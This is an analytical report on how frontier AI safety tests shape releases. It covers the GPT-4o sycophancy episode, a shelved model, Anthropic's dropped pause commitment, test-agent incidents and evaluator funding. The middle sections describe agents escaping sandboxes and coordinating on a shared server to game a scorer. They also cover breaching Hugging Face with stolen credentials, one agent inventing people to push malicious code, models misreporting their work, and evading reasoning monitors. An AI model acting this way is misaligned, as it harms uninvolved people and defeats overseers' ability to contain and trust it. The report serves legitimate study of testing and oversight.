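OpenAI's thresholds for dangerous abilities did not protect against a chatbot that agreed with its users too much. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about how this happened.

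The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of a chatbot's memory of past conversations and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so this signal could reward flattery. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before launch, OpenAI ran four kinds of checks:

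- Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness.
- Safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, and also covered questions about subjects such as suicide and health.
- Experienced staff chatted with the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks".
- A small number of ordinary users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

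None of these tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The automated results looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers noticed a change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off. None of them called it sycophantic, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time.

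OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against a vague unease among experts. It released the model, mainly because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because, like the training, it relied on users' approval, so a model that had learnt to please people was bound to do well.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use had shown that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the damage, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In those few days, the update reached far more people than any test had.

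OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

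The model passed the tests it was given, so OpenAI did not ignore a failed test. In a sense, the results decided the release, and they led to the wrong decision. The account is OpenAI's own, but it is credible because it reflects badly on the company and because millions of people had seen the behaviour themselves.

Commercial pressure can also weaken a test before it produces a result. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had limited safety testing of the original GPT-4o to one week to meet its launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had only days for tests that had once taken months. Both reports relied largely on unnamed sources. OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o and attributed the later speed-up to more efficient, automated testing. Automation makes a fixed set of questions much faster to run, but it helps less with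 finding a problem that nobody has written a question about, as with sycophancy. Outside tests can still be short, as Apollo's was for GPT-6 Astra.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, didn't always report accurately what it had done, and sometimes continued beyond its authorised task without asking (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

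Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It was less likely to give up when a task became difficult, which was an improvement, but a model that persists may also keep going when it should stop and ask for permission. The long-running model that spent an hour getting out of its sandbox had the same problem. Jain described the decision as a trade-off between persistence and the risk of not stopping to ask.

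This cancellation is the best public evidence that an alignment test can stop a release. OpenAI had a launch date and strong competitors, and there is no sign that outsiders forced it to cancel. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised that certain problems, including deception, could block a launch. The cancellation is consistent with that promise, but nothing shows that the promise caused it.

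Jain told the Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Journal's report didn't name them. Without the evaluations' names or scores, outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell. The cancellation may also have cost OpenAI less than it seems, because the company still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. The next day it introduced GPT-6.1 Sol, advertised as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price.

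Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later, on November 17, after using the time to establish stronger safeguards. The new model behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to OpenAI's system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That sounds similar to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have fixed the worst of the problem and accepted the rest, but it has not published the GPT-6.1 figures that would show this.

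The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some trials, was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Its resistance to jailbreaks got worse at first, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests it refuses. It was the first model OpenAI released that reached the High level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. thezvi argues that alignment scores that merely stay level are a bad sign, because models are becoming more powerful and tests more misleading. This is persuasive, given how much better the model had become at recognising tests. OpenAI will now release a model that reaches several danger levels and gets worse on some safety measures if its leaders consider the safeguards sufficient.

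### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed its promise to pause training. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the old policy required the company to stop training when it reached a threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. The new policy allows more flexible responses.

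Anthropic's main argument is that if it pauses alone, rivals will continue, and the most careful company will fall behind while less careful ones decide how the technology develops. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also pointed to a lack of effective regulation. Some protections that only make sense if everyone adopts them became recommendations to the whole industry. They include RAND Security Level 4, a demanding standard for protecting a model from theft.

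Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections when it made the change, as GovAI emphasises. It replaced the pause with a published safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with provision for outside reviewers. Anthropic (2026) presented these as ways to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps this structure.

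Critics replied that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalls that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. They said he should hold Anthropic to this explicit commitment rather than to any vaguer promises it might have made. Anthropic's side accepted responsibility for giving people the impression that the policy was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some observers now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep.

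The critics have the better case on whether Anthropic kept its commitment, even if the new policy turns out to be reasonable. Anthropic is probably right that pausing alone would achieve less than pausing jointly with other developers, but that was just as true when it first published the policy in 2023, and a promise to pause only matters when pausing would hurt the company. OpenAI's framework has a similar weakness, because it lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

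On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was holding back the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the hold applies to some of the company's frontier models and will last until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse meet a higher standard. Anthropic also moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, and may delay it further. Amodei described the training delay as a precaution, not a response to any incident.

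These decisions are expensive, and Anthropic made them less than two weeks after its stock market debut, so they are good evidence that it still takes safety seriously. They are weaker evidence that test results control its releases, because no threshold required the delay and the executives who chose to pause can choose when to resume. Amodei doesn't think voluntary commitments are enough, and wants regulators to be able to stop the training or release of a model that doesn't meet safety requirements. But he opposes stopping AI development altogether, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable" in a passage quoted by KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

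### Why dangerous abilities rarely stop a launch

Test results mainly affect which safeguards accompany a release and, to a lesser extent, when it happens. This is because the rules let the developer of a model that is good at hacking add filters, vet customers and monitor their accounts, so a worrying capability result nearly always leaves a way to launch. Bad behaviour is harder to offset with safeguards. A monitor may catch an agent that oversteps its instructions, but customers can't rely on an agent that misreports its own work, and the company has to fix the model itself. That may be why the one prominent model that OpenAI shelved had failed on behaviour, while models at the highest danger level for hacking went on sale.

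The public record probably understates how often tests stop a model from being released as it is. When an early checkpoint fails a test and the developer retrains it, outsiders usually never hear about it. GPT-6.1 Astra became news because it had a name and a planned launch. The record also depends on what companies disclose, and they have more reason to publicise a cautious decision than a warning they overruled. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If the case goes to trial, internal documents could show how often OpenAI overruled such warnings.

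Real incidents have had at least as much effect as test scores. The attack on Hugging Face led to one pause in training. Then, on September 20, an OpenAI model in training got through a gap in the controls meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. A monitor alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese account of the company's November safety statement.

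Since then, OpenAI has begun to demand evidence of safety earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it argues that developers should have to document why a major reinforcement learning run is safe before they continue it. It aims eventually to produce safety cases, the structured arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those industries do. OpenAI says the extra evidence slows its releases. Although the company would still be judging its own evidence, a requirement like this could give test results more influence than a check just before launch, because during training it has spent less on the model and customers aren't yet waiting for it.

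## Can safety testing itself do harm?

Safety testing did harm in 2026, when AI agents taking hacking tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI attacked real people and organisations unconnected to the tests. Testing can also do harm indirectly, if a good result makes people careless or if developers start training models to do well on tests of dangerous skills. There is some evidence for the first indirect harm and less for the second.

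### Why hacking tests are risky

To find out how well a model can hack, testers have to tell it to attack something. They also switch off the filters that would block the attack in a public product. OpenAI let some of its test agents reason for far longer than any customer's agent could. Testers therefore create a stronger and less restrained attacker than the public product, and rely on a sandbox to contain it.

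Most sandboxes have some openings. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from a shared internal server. UK AISI gave its agents access to the open internet because a human attacker would have it.

Tasks that can't be solved as intended add to the danger. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An agent does no damage if it gives up on such a task, but OpenAI had trained the main model in these tests to be highly persistent, and the longer its agents worked, the more likely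 they were to start probing the sandbox.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The problem began during ordinary training, two months before the attack. On May 12, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note on the shared server asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the server as a message board. By May 26, agents had used tips from these notes to get onto the internet, and an OpenAI team had noticed some of this activity.

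In late June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. Staff traced a June 27 security alert to the evaluation, but the on-call team advised them not to stop it because they didn't need to. On July 4 the agents' traffic overwhelmed the server. Staff then discovered the takeover, rebuilt the server with tighter restrictions and let the hacking tests resume on July 7. The leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't know how much the agents were communicating.

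OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Late on July 8, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help on the rebuilt server. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

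Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, which would have earned them a perfect score if they had submitted it. But they had read the benchmark's research paper, and they expected the scorer to check the record of their work and fail them for cheating. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. They divided up the work, and some ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the rest.

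On July 10, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next day, the same agent extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of others switched to attacking Hugging Face. About 700 eventually took part. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but METR describes only one that refused to join. The agents ran code on 41 of the software containers that process Hugging Face's data and downloaded four private code repositories.

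OpenAI and METR give different motives for the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, and Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation in July. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, with understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60. The investigators didn't check these labels in detail. On either account, the agents had no interest in harming Hugging Face. They wanted a better score, and any scored test can create that incentive.

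Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI. It cut the agents off on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its data. OpenAI began its investigation only on July 19, when an alert showed that agents were attacking its own research systems. On July 20 staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, realised that the two incidents were probably connected, told Hugging Face and stopped ExploitGym. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21 and had stopped all use of the research model by July 25.

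The agents had been on the internet for 11 days before that alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to a faster response, and says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI is making the claim with hindsight. Signs of hacking are also easy to dismiss when they come from a hacking test. On June 27 staff did get an alert, traced it to the right evaluation and let the agents continue.

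According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the 2026 incidents were a stunt to show off the new models' power. That is hard to believe of this incident, because the victim discovered and announced the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

### Other tests that reached real targets

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for models that had got online. It found six affected runs in three incidents, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in each incident a Claude model broke into the real systems of a different organisation. The models had been told they had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor the victims noticed the break-ins at the time, according to GovTech. A model that has been told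 it is offline has some reason to treat a real company as part of the exercise, so these incidents look more like a mistake by the testers than the Hugging Face attack does.

UK AISI's case is harder to explain that way. Between July 25 and 28, agents in a simulated hacking exercise took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. All 19 came from 10 of the 122 runs, and most were part of one agent's long effort to slip malicious code into an open-source project. The agent invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code, and edited its earlier posts when someone challenged them. The maintainer refused the code. AISI noticed the unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped the runs within about an hour. It has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases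 harm was narrowly avoided.

| Who ran the test | What failed | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents got online through a shared server, and staff let testing continue after early alerts | Hugging Face, users of other online services, and OpenAI's own research systems |
| Anthropic, using a third party's test environment | A misconfiguration left an internet connection open | Three unnamed organisations, and users of a public software library where a malicious package stayed up for about an hour |
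| UK AISI | Internet access was open on purpose, nobody monitored the runs live, and some tasks were set up wrongly | An open-source project's maintainer and other users of GitHub |

Agents misbehaved in about one in 12 of AISI's runs and one in 23,500 of Anthropic's. These rates aren't comparable, because AISI's agents had internet access from the start, while Anthropic was looking for escapes from environments that should have been sealed. But even Anthropic's rate is too high for a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of misbehavior across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate or review the worst.

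### Repairs, and the cost of testing less

OpenAI removed the shared server from its test environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in isolated virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, and is building a way to halt every copy of an evaluation at once. AISI will require a specific reason for giving agents internet access and will check that each task has a legitimate solution. It is also adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations while it investigated with METR and the security firm Irregular. The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Claude Accessed Real Organizations During AI Security Testing* lists stronger containment and closer oversight of outside test environments among the changes Anthropic planned before resuming.

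Removing impossible tasks should help. ExploitGym has 198 tasks (22% of the total) that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them won't be enough, though, because some of AISI's agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

Clearer instructions are another easy fix. AISI hadn't told its agents to leave real people alone. When it explicitly put the internet off limits in simulated exercises with GPT-6 Astra, attacks on outside targets nearly disappeared. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, running ExploitGym with the software and instructions from its Codex product cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to as little as 1% of their usual rate. But instructions can't replace a secure sandbox. OpenAI had told the ExploitGym agents to use only the specified flaw,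 and they put enormous effort into getting around that rule.

Pausing tests is also risky, because a company that keeps training without testing will know less and less about how much protection its model needs. OpenAI limited this problem by pausing some of its training as well, and it had other hacking tests to rate GPT-6 Astra. Tighter sandboxes also make results less informative, because an agent without internet access may score lower than a criminal's agent would. Testing can also reveal real flaws, as when OpenAI's agents discovered several unknown vulnerabilities in the software on the shared server. OpenAI then helped the software's maker, JFrog, check the patches. A properly contained test could have found the same flaws without an attack on another company.

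### False reassurance

A good test result can lead people to drop precautions they still need. The clearest evidence concerns a tester, AISI. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It also saw no clear need to forbid attacks on real people, because the models had been through alignment training. OpenAI made a comparable mistake when it trusted good test results for the flattering version of GPT-4o.

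It is harder to show that published results make customers or governments less careful, since nobody knows what those groups would have done without the results. The risk is still real because many people already mistake a promise of testing for a promise of safety. Withholding results would only leave people to rely on the company's reputation. It would be more useful to state which model and conditions a result covers, and to treat it as out of date when either changes. AISI mistakenly applied a judgement about weaker models to stronger ones.

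### Tests as targets

A hacking benchmark with an automatic scorer provides the problems, environment and grades a developer needs for reinforcement learning. A company could therefore train a model on a test meant to warn of dangerous hacking ability, and so give the model that ability. OpenAI's report describes ExploitGym only as an evaluation, so the Hugging Face attack isn't an example of this. Scores on some tests of dangerous knowledge also rise with general ability, so a rising score doesn't prove that a company trained its model on the test.

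Companies sometimes aim for the abilities that these tests measure, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber. But people who defend networks will pay for a model that can hack, so OpenAI would probably have wanted one even if nobody had designed a test of dangerous hacking.

There is better evidence that badly sealed tasks teach models to cheat. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI found that both cheating and probing of systems outside the task became more common over the training runs that led to the Hugging Face attack. A developer that trained a model on a hacking test with similar holes could end up rewarding break-ins.

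Publishing the details of a test can also help models beat it. The ExploitGym agents used the benchmark's public paper to work out how it generated its flags, and the paper also led them to expect an inspection of their work. But outside researchers need such details to judge whether a test is any good.

### Would people be safer without these tests?

AISI defends its work as a way to discover such behaviour before more capable models are in wide use. Without the tests, the models would still encounter hard tasks and an open internet, but while working for customers who may not be watching. The history of the Hugging Face attack supports this argument. The agents started their message board during ordinary training, over a missing file, and the long-running model that broke out of its sandbox to publish its work was being used for research. Criminals will also try to get round the filters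 that testers switch off.

The argument works well for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but less well for the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI never intended to release that model, and it says the filters on its public products would have flagged the attack. The test therefore exposed Hugging Face to a danger it would probably not have faced from OpenAI's customers. The need to test can justify running a dangerous agent in a secure sandbox, but not making other companies bear the risk if the sandbox fails. Instead of testing a research model less, a developer that can't contain it can stop running it, as OpenAI eventually did.

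## How do money and staff for testing compare with those for building AI?

Far more money and people go into building AI than into testing it from outside. Independent evaluators and government institutes have tens of millions of dollars each at most, while the largest technology companies invest hundreds of billions a year. Reasonable estimates of spending on outside testing as a share of spending on building range from about 0.01% to more than 1%, depending on what one counts. Money isn't every tester's main problem. METR, for example, raised about $71 million in six months in 2026 and still couldn't find enough people to hire.

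### Why people disagree about the ratio

"Safety spending" has no agreed meaning. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI rebuilt the sandboxes that hold its test agents, and the cost could be classed as safety, ordinary computer security or research. Refusal training reduces misuse, but it also makes a chatbot easier to sell to businesses, so it could count as product development too. A narrow count includes only the people and computers that run safety tests. A broad one adds alignment research, security and the teams that deal with abusive accounts. A company that wants to look careful will prefer the broad count and its critics the narrow one, though both can be accurate.

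Outsiders can't say for certain how the money and staff for testing compare with those for building AI, because AI companies don't publish safety budgets. They occasionally disclose the size of a team or a one-off commitment, usually when it reflects well on them.

The cost of building AI is no easier to isolate. Companies may use the same data centre to train a new model, answer customers' questions, store customers' files and run safety tests, so a little of their spending on data centres goes to testing.

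Adding up the published sums would not show how much was spent on testing in any one year, because the sums measure different things. A government budget is what an agency can spend in one year. A donor's commitment is a promise of money that may arrive over several years. Investors in a testing start-up expect a profit, and the start-up may spend much of their money on finding customers.

### What outside testers have to spend

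METR's income has grown quickly. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that the Audacious Project, which pools large donations, raised about $38 million that October for a joint testing project by METR and the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR. Business Standard puts the latest commitments to METR at about $71 million, and AI Engineer's directory entry *AI evaluation and safety research* dates them to the six months before August 2026. At that pace, METR would raise about ten times as much in a year as it did in 2024.

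FAR.AI, which compared the cost of jailbreaking four leading models, secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025. Only part of this will pay for tests of current models, because *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) also lists fellowships, conferences, a governance team and longer-term research as uses for the money.

Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, is one of FAR.AI's main supporters. It also supports Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026, after two smaller ones that year for computing and for a tracker of data centres. Whether this counts as money for safety testing is debatable, because FrontierMath helps people forecast what models will be able to do, but a high score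 on it isn't in itself a danger sign.

The AI Safety Fund, which also supports FAR.AI, started in October 2023 with more than $10 million from AI companies and philanthropists. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' joint body, set up the fund to pay for independent research.

Some useful grants are much smaller. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes $500,000 for FAR.AI and $200,000 for Apart Research, both to test how readily models manipulate people. A third grant, of $63,000, supports a public dashboard of test results in a common format. The European Union's AI Office, which covers 27 countries, needs the work funded by the two larger grants to enforce its rules, so it was relying on a charity for part of its testing.

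Commercial evaluators find it easier to raise money. Vals AI, which builds tests from real professional tasks, raised $40 million in August 2026 at a $400 million valuation, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised it. LMArena, which helps developers compare the quality of their models' answers, raised $150 million in January at a $1.7 billion valuation (SiliconANGLE, *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation*, 2026). That round was larger than the commitments to METR and FAR.AI combined.

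The difference probably reflects who benefits. A business will pay to learn which model does its paperwork best because it keeps the benefit. A test that reveals a model could help someone make a weapon benefits nearly everyone a little, but few people would pay for it, so donors and governments have to cover much of the cost of such testing.

| Organisation | Amount | Date or period | Kind of money |
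|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $13.6 million | 2024 | Contributions |
| METR | About $71 million | Six months to August 2026 | Commitments |
| FAR.AI | Over $30 million | 2025 | Commitments |
| Epoch AI | $26.1 million | January to October 2026 | Grants from Coefficient Giving |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | October 2023 | Starting capital |
| Vals AI | $40 million | August 2026 | Investment |
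| LMArena | $150 million | January 2026 | Investment |
| UK AISI | £60 million (about $80 million) | 2026/27 | Annual budget |
| CAISI | $11 million | Fiscal year 2026 | Annual budget |

### Government budgets

UK AISI's budget is falling slightly. DSIT (2025), the British science department that runs the institute, allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. If prices rise by 2% a year, the 2029/30 budget will buy about 16% less than the 2025/26 budget. DSIT says the plan will maintain current operations and that it may move money between programmes later. Each generation of models takes longer to test than the last, so this is a modest aim. Not all of the money pays for testing, since AISI also offers more than £15 million in research grants.

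DSIT reports that it has committed up to £500 million to its Sovereign AI Unit, which aims to build up Britain's own AI industry. That maximum is more than eight times what AISI gets in a year, though it is not a yearly budget.

CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in 2026. Congress set the $10 million as a maximum. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes Congress as directing "no less than" $55 million to AI research at NIST, the centre's parent agency, but only "up to" $10 million to the centre.

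The administration has requested $28 million for the centre for fiscal year 2027, up from its current $11 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The same request would cut laboratory programmes at NIST, the centre's parent, from $844 million to $729 million. House members also asked the committees that control spending to fully fund NIST's AI work (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026).

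A larger increase depends on new legislation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a House committee approved a bill by the California Republican Jay Obernolte that would put the centre into law. In November, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) described a House bill, also backed by Obernolte, that would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. That would give it more money than UK AISI, whereas $28 million would give it about a third as much as UK AISI. Congress usually has to pass a separate spending law before an agency receives the money that a bill like this authorises.

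### $71 million against $725 billion

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, which covers long-lasting assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. Tom's Hardware published that figure after their first-quarter results, and Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans.

METR's commitments are a tiny share of this:

$71 million ÷ $725 billion = 0.000098, or about 0.01%.

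The four companies planned to spend about $10,200 in one year for every dollar of the $71 million that donors promised METR.

A shortage of money in the industry doesn't explain why outside testing is small. A charge of 0.1% of these companies' capital spending would raise $725 million a year, ten times what METR collected in its best six months.

METR's $71 million is about 0.01% of the $725 billion, but that isn't the share of AI spending that goes to safety. METR is only one tester, and its $71 million leaves out tests that developers run themselves. The $725 billion includes spending on ordinary cloud services and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. OpenAI and Anthropic make many of the models that METR tests, but the $725 billion leaves out most of their spending because they rent much of their computing from others.

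Adding FAR.AI's commitments and the annual budgets of UK AISI and CAISI brings the total to about $192 million, which is still less than 0.03% of $725 billion. This total is a little too high for a single year. Donors may spread their commitments over several years, and some of the money is counted twice because METR names AISI among its funders.

Comparing the testers' money with research spending instead changes the share much more. OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, according to The Information, a technology news site. At that rate, it would have spent $13.4 billion over the year. The testers' $192 million is 1.4% of that, about 50 times the previous share. Research spending is better for showing how companies divide their effort because it leaves out most of the cost of serving customers. But this figure covers only one developer, and it is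 from 2025, so the share for 2026 is probably lower.

We can't tell from these ratios how much testing would be enough. The cost of testing depends on the number of models, the number of dangers to check and the length of each test, all of which have grown. It doesn't double when a model's owner builds a second data centre to serve it, just as the cost of crash-testing a car doesn't double when the manufacturer sells twice as many. A model that can work for days needs tests that last for days. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in computing credits, according to a critical blog post by the security specialist Davi Ottenheimer (Ottenheimer (2026), in *METR DFIR Role*). CAISI's whole budget would cover about 27 inquiries of that size, with nothing left for staff.

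### How many people test AI

Outside testers also have few staff. UK AISI has just over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT, and has tested more than 30 advanced models. METR had about 35 employees in the summer of 2026, and in November its website listed 25 people as technical staff, not counting its leadership. FAR.AI began the year with 15 researchers and planned to have more than 30 within a year. Together, these three organisations, which are among the most prominent outside testers, had roughly 150 people.

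In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that the wider field of AI safety had about 600 people worldwide working full time on technical safety and about 500 on related work such as policy. He counted staff organisation by organisation and included researchers inside AI companies. Many of these people never test a model before release; they may study how neural networks represent ideas, or draft legislation. Fewer than 600 could take over a pre-release evaluation at short notice, but nobody has counted them.

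In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI laboratories signed an open letter warning that AI might already be developing faster than people could control it. The signatories outnumbered METR's staff by about 37 to one, and the laboratories also employ people who didn't sign. Some signatories work on safety, so the ratio doesn't strictly compare builders with testers.

CAISI has lost staff it needed. The Associated Press reports that people have left, that the government fired a director within days of hiring them in April, and that the successor resigned after a few months. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House. If a centre with $11 million spent all of it on salaries, it could employ at most 22 people at the $500,000 that METR offers for some posts.

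### Why METR can't hire enough people

Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR in 2022, told Business Insider that her organisation can now raise the money it needs but that a shortage of talented people holds it back. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) summarises the Business Insider report in Chinese. Ideally, Barnes would make the team many times larger. Her colleague Neev Parikh said the shortage already limits how many questions METR can study, especially about how models reason internally.

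This testimony is fairly convincing, because charities rarely announce that they have enough money. It also marks a change from an earlier appeal for donations in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, where Barnes wrote that fundraising partly limited METR's recruiting because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. METR has since raised its income and its salaries, but the shortage remains.

In the summer of 2026, METR advertised jobs paying up to $503,000 a year. Ottenheimer found a later METR advertisement for a specialist in investigating computer break-ins, with a salary of $402,048 to $578,583. METR's president, Chris Painter, says its pay is close to what AI companies offer, except that METR has no shares to give.

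Shares can be worth more than a salary when a company is growing fast. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 could make its employees more or less willing to take jobs that don't offer shares. Those who can sell their shares may feel free to leave, but those who have to stay for several years to receive theirs have a stronger reason to wait. To avoid conflicts of interest, METR's rules exclude donations from employees of frontier AI companies, so it can't raise money from this new wealth.

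Painter thinks that more company employees would join if governments set up a clear system of regulation, and that the field could then grow very quickly. If he is right, enough people are qualified, but too few see outside testing as a career. The open letter partly supports this view, since over 1,300 laboratory employees were worried enough to sign it, and METR could double in size by recruiting 35 of them.

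Vals AI's growth also suggests that people will join an evaluator when the terms suit them. The company tripled its team in six months, according to Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*, though a small team is easier to triple than a large one. Vals AI can also offer shares, and its work calls for different skills, such as turning a lawyer's or accountant's job into a test.

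Training new people is slower. FAR.AI plans to support more than 20 fellows a year. METR would need 315 more people to grow tenfold, which would take nearly 16 years at 20 a year, even if every fellow joined METR. Other training programmes exist, but new graduates can't immediately replace someone who has spent five years inside a laboratory and knows where a test is likely to go wrong.

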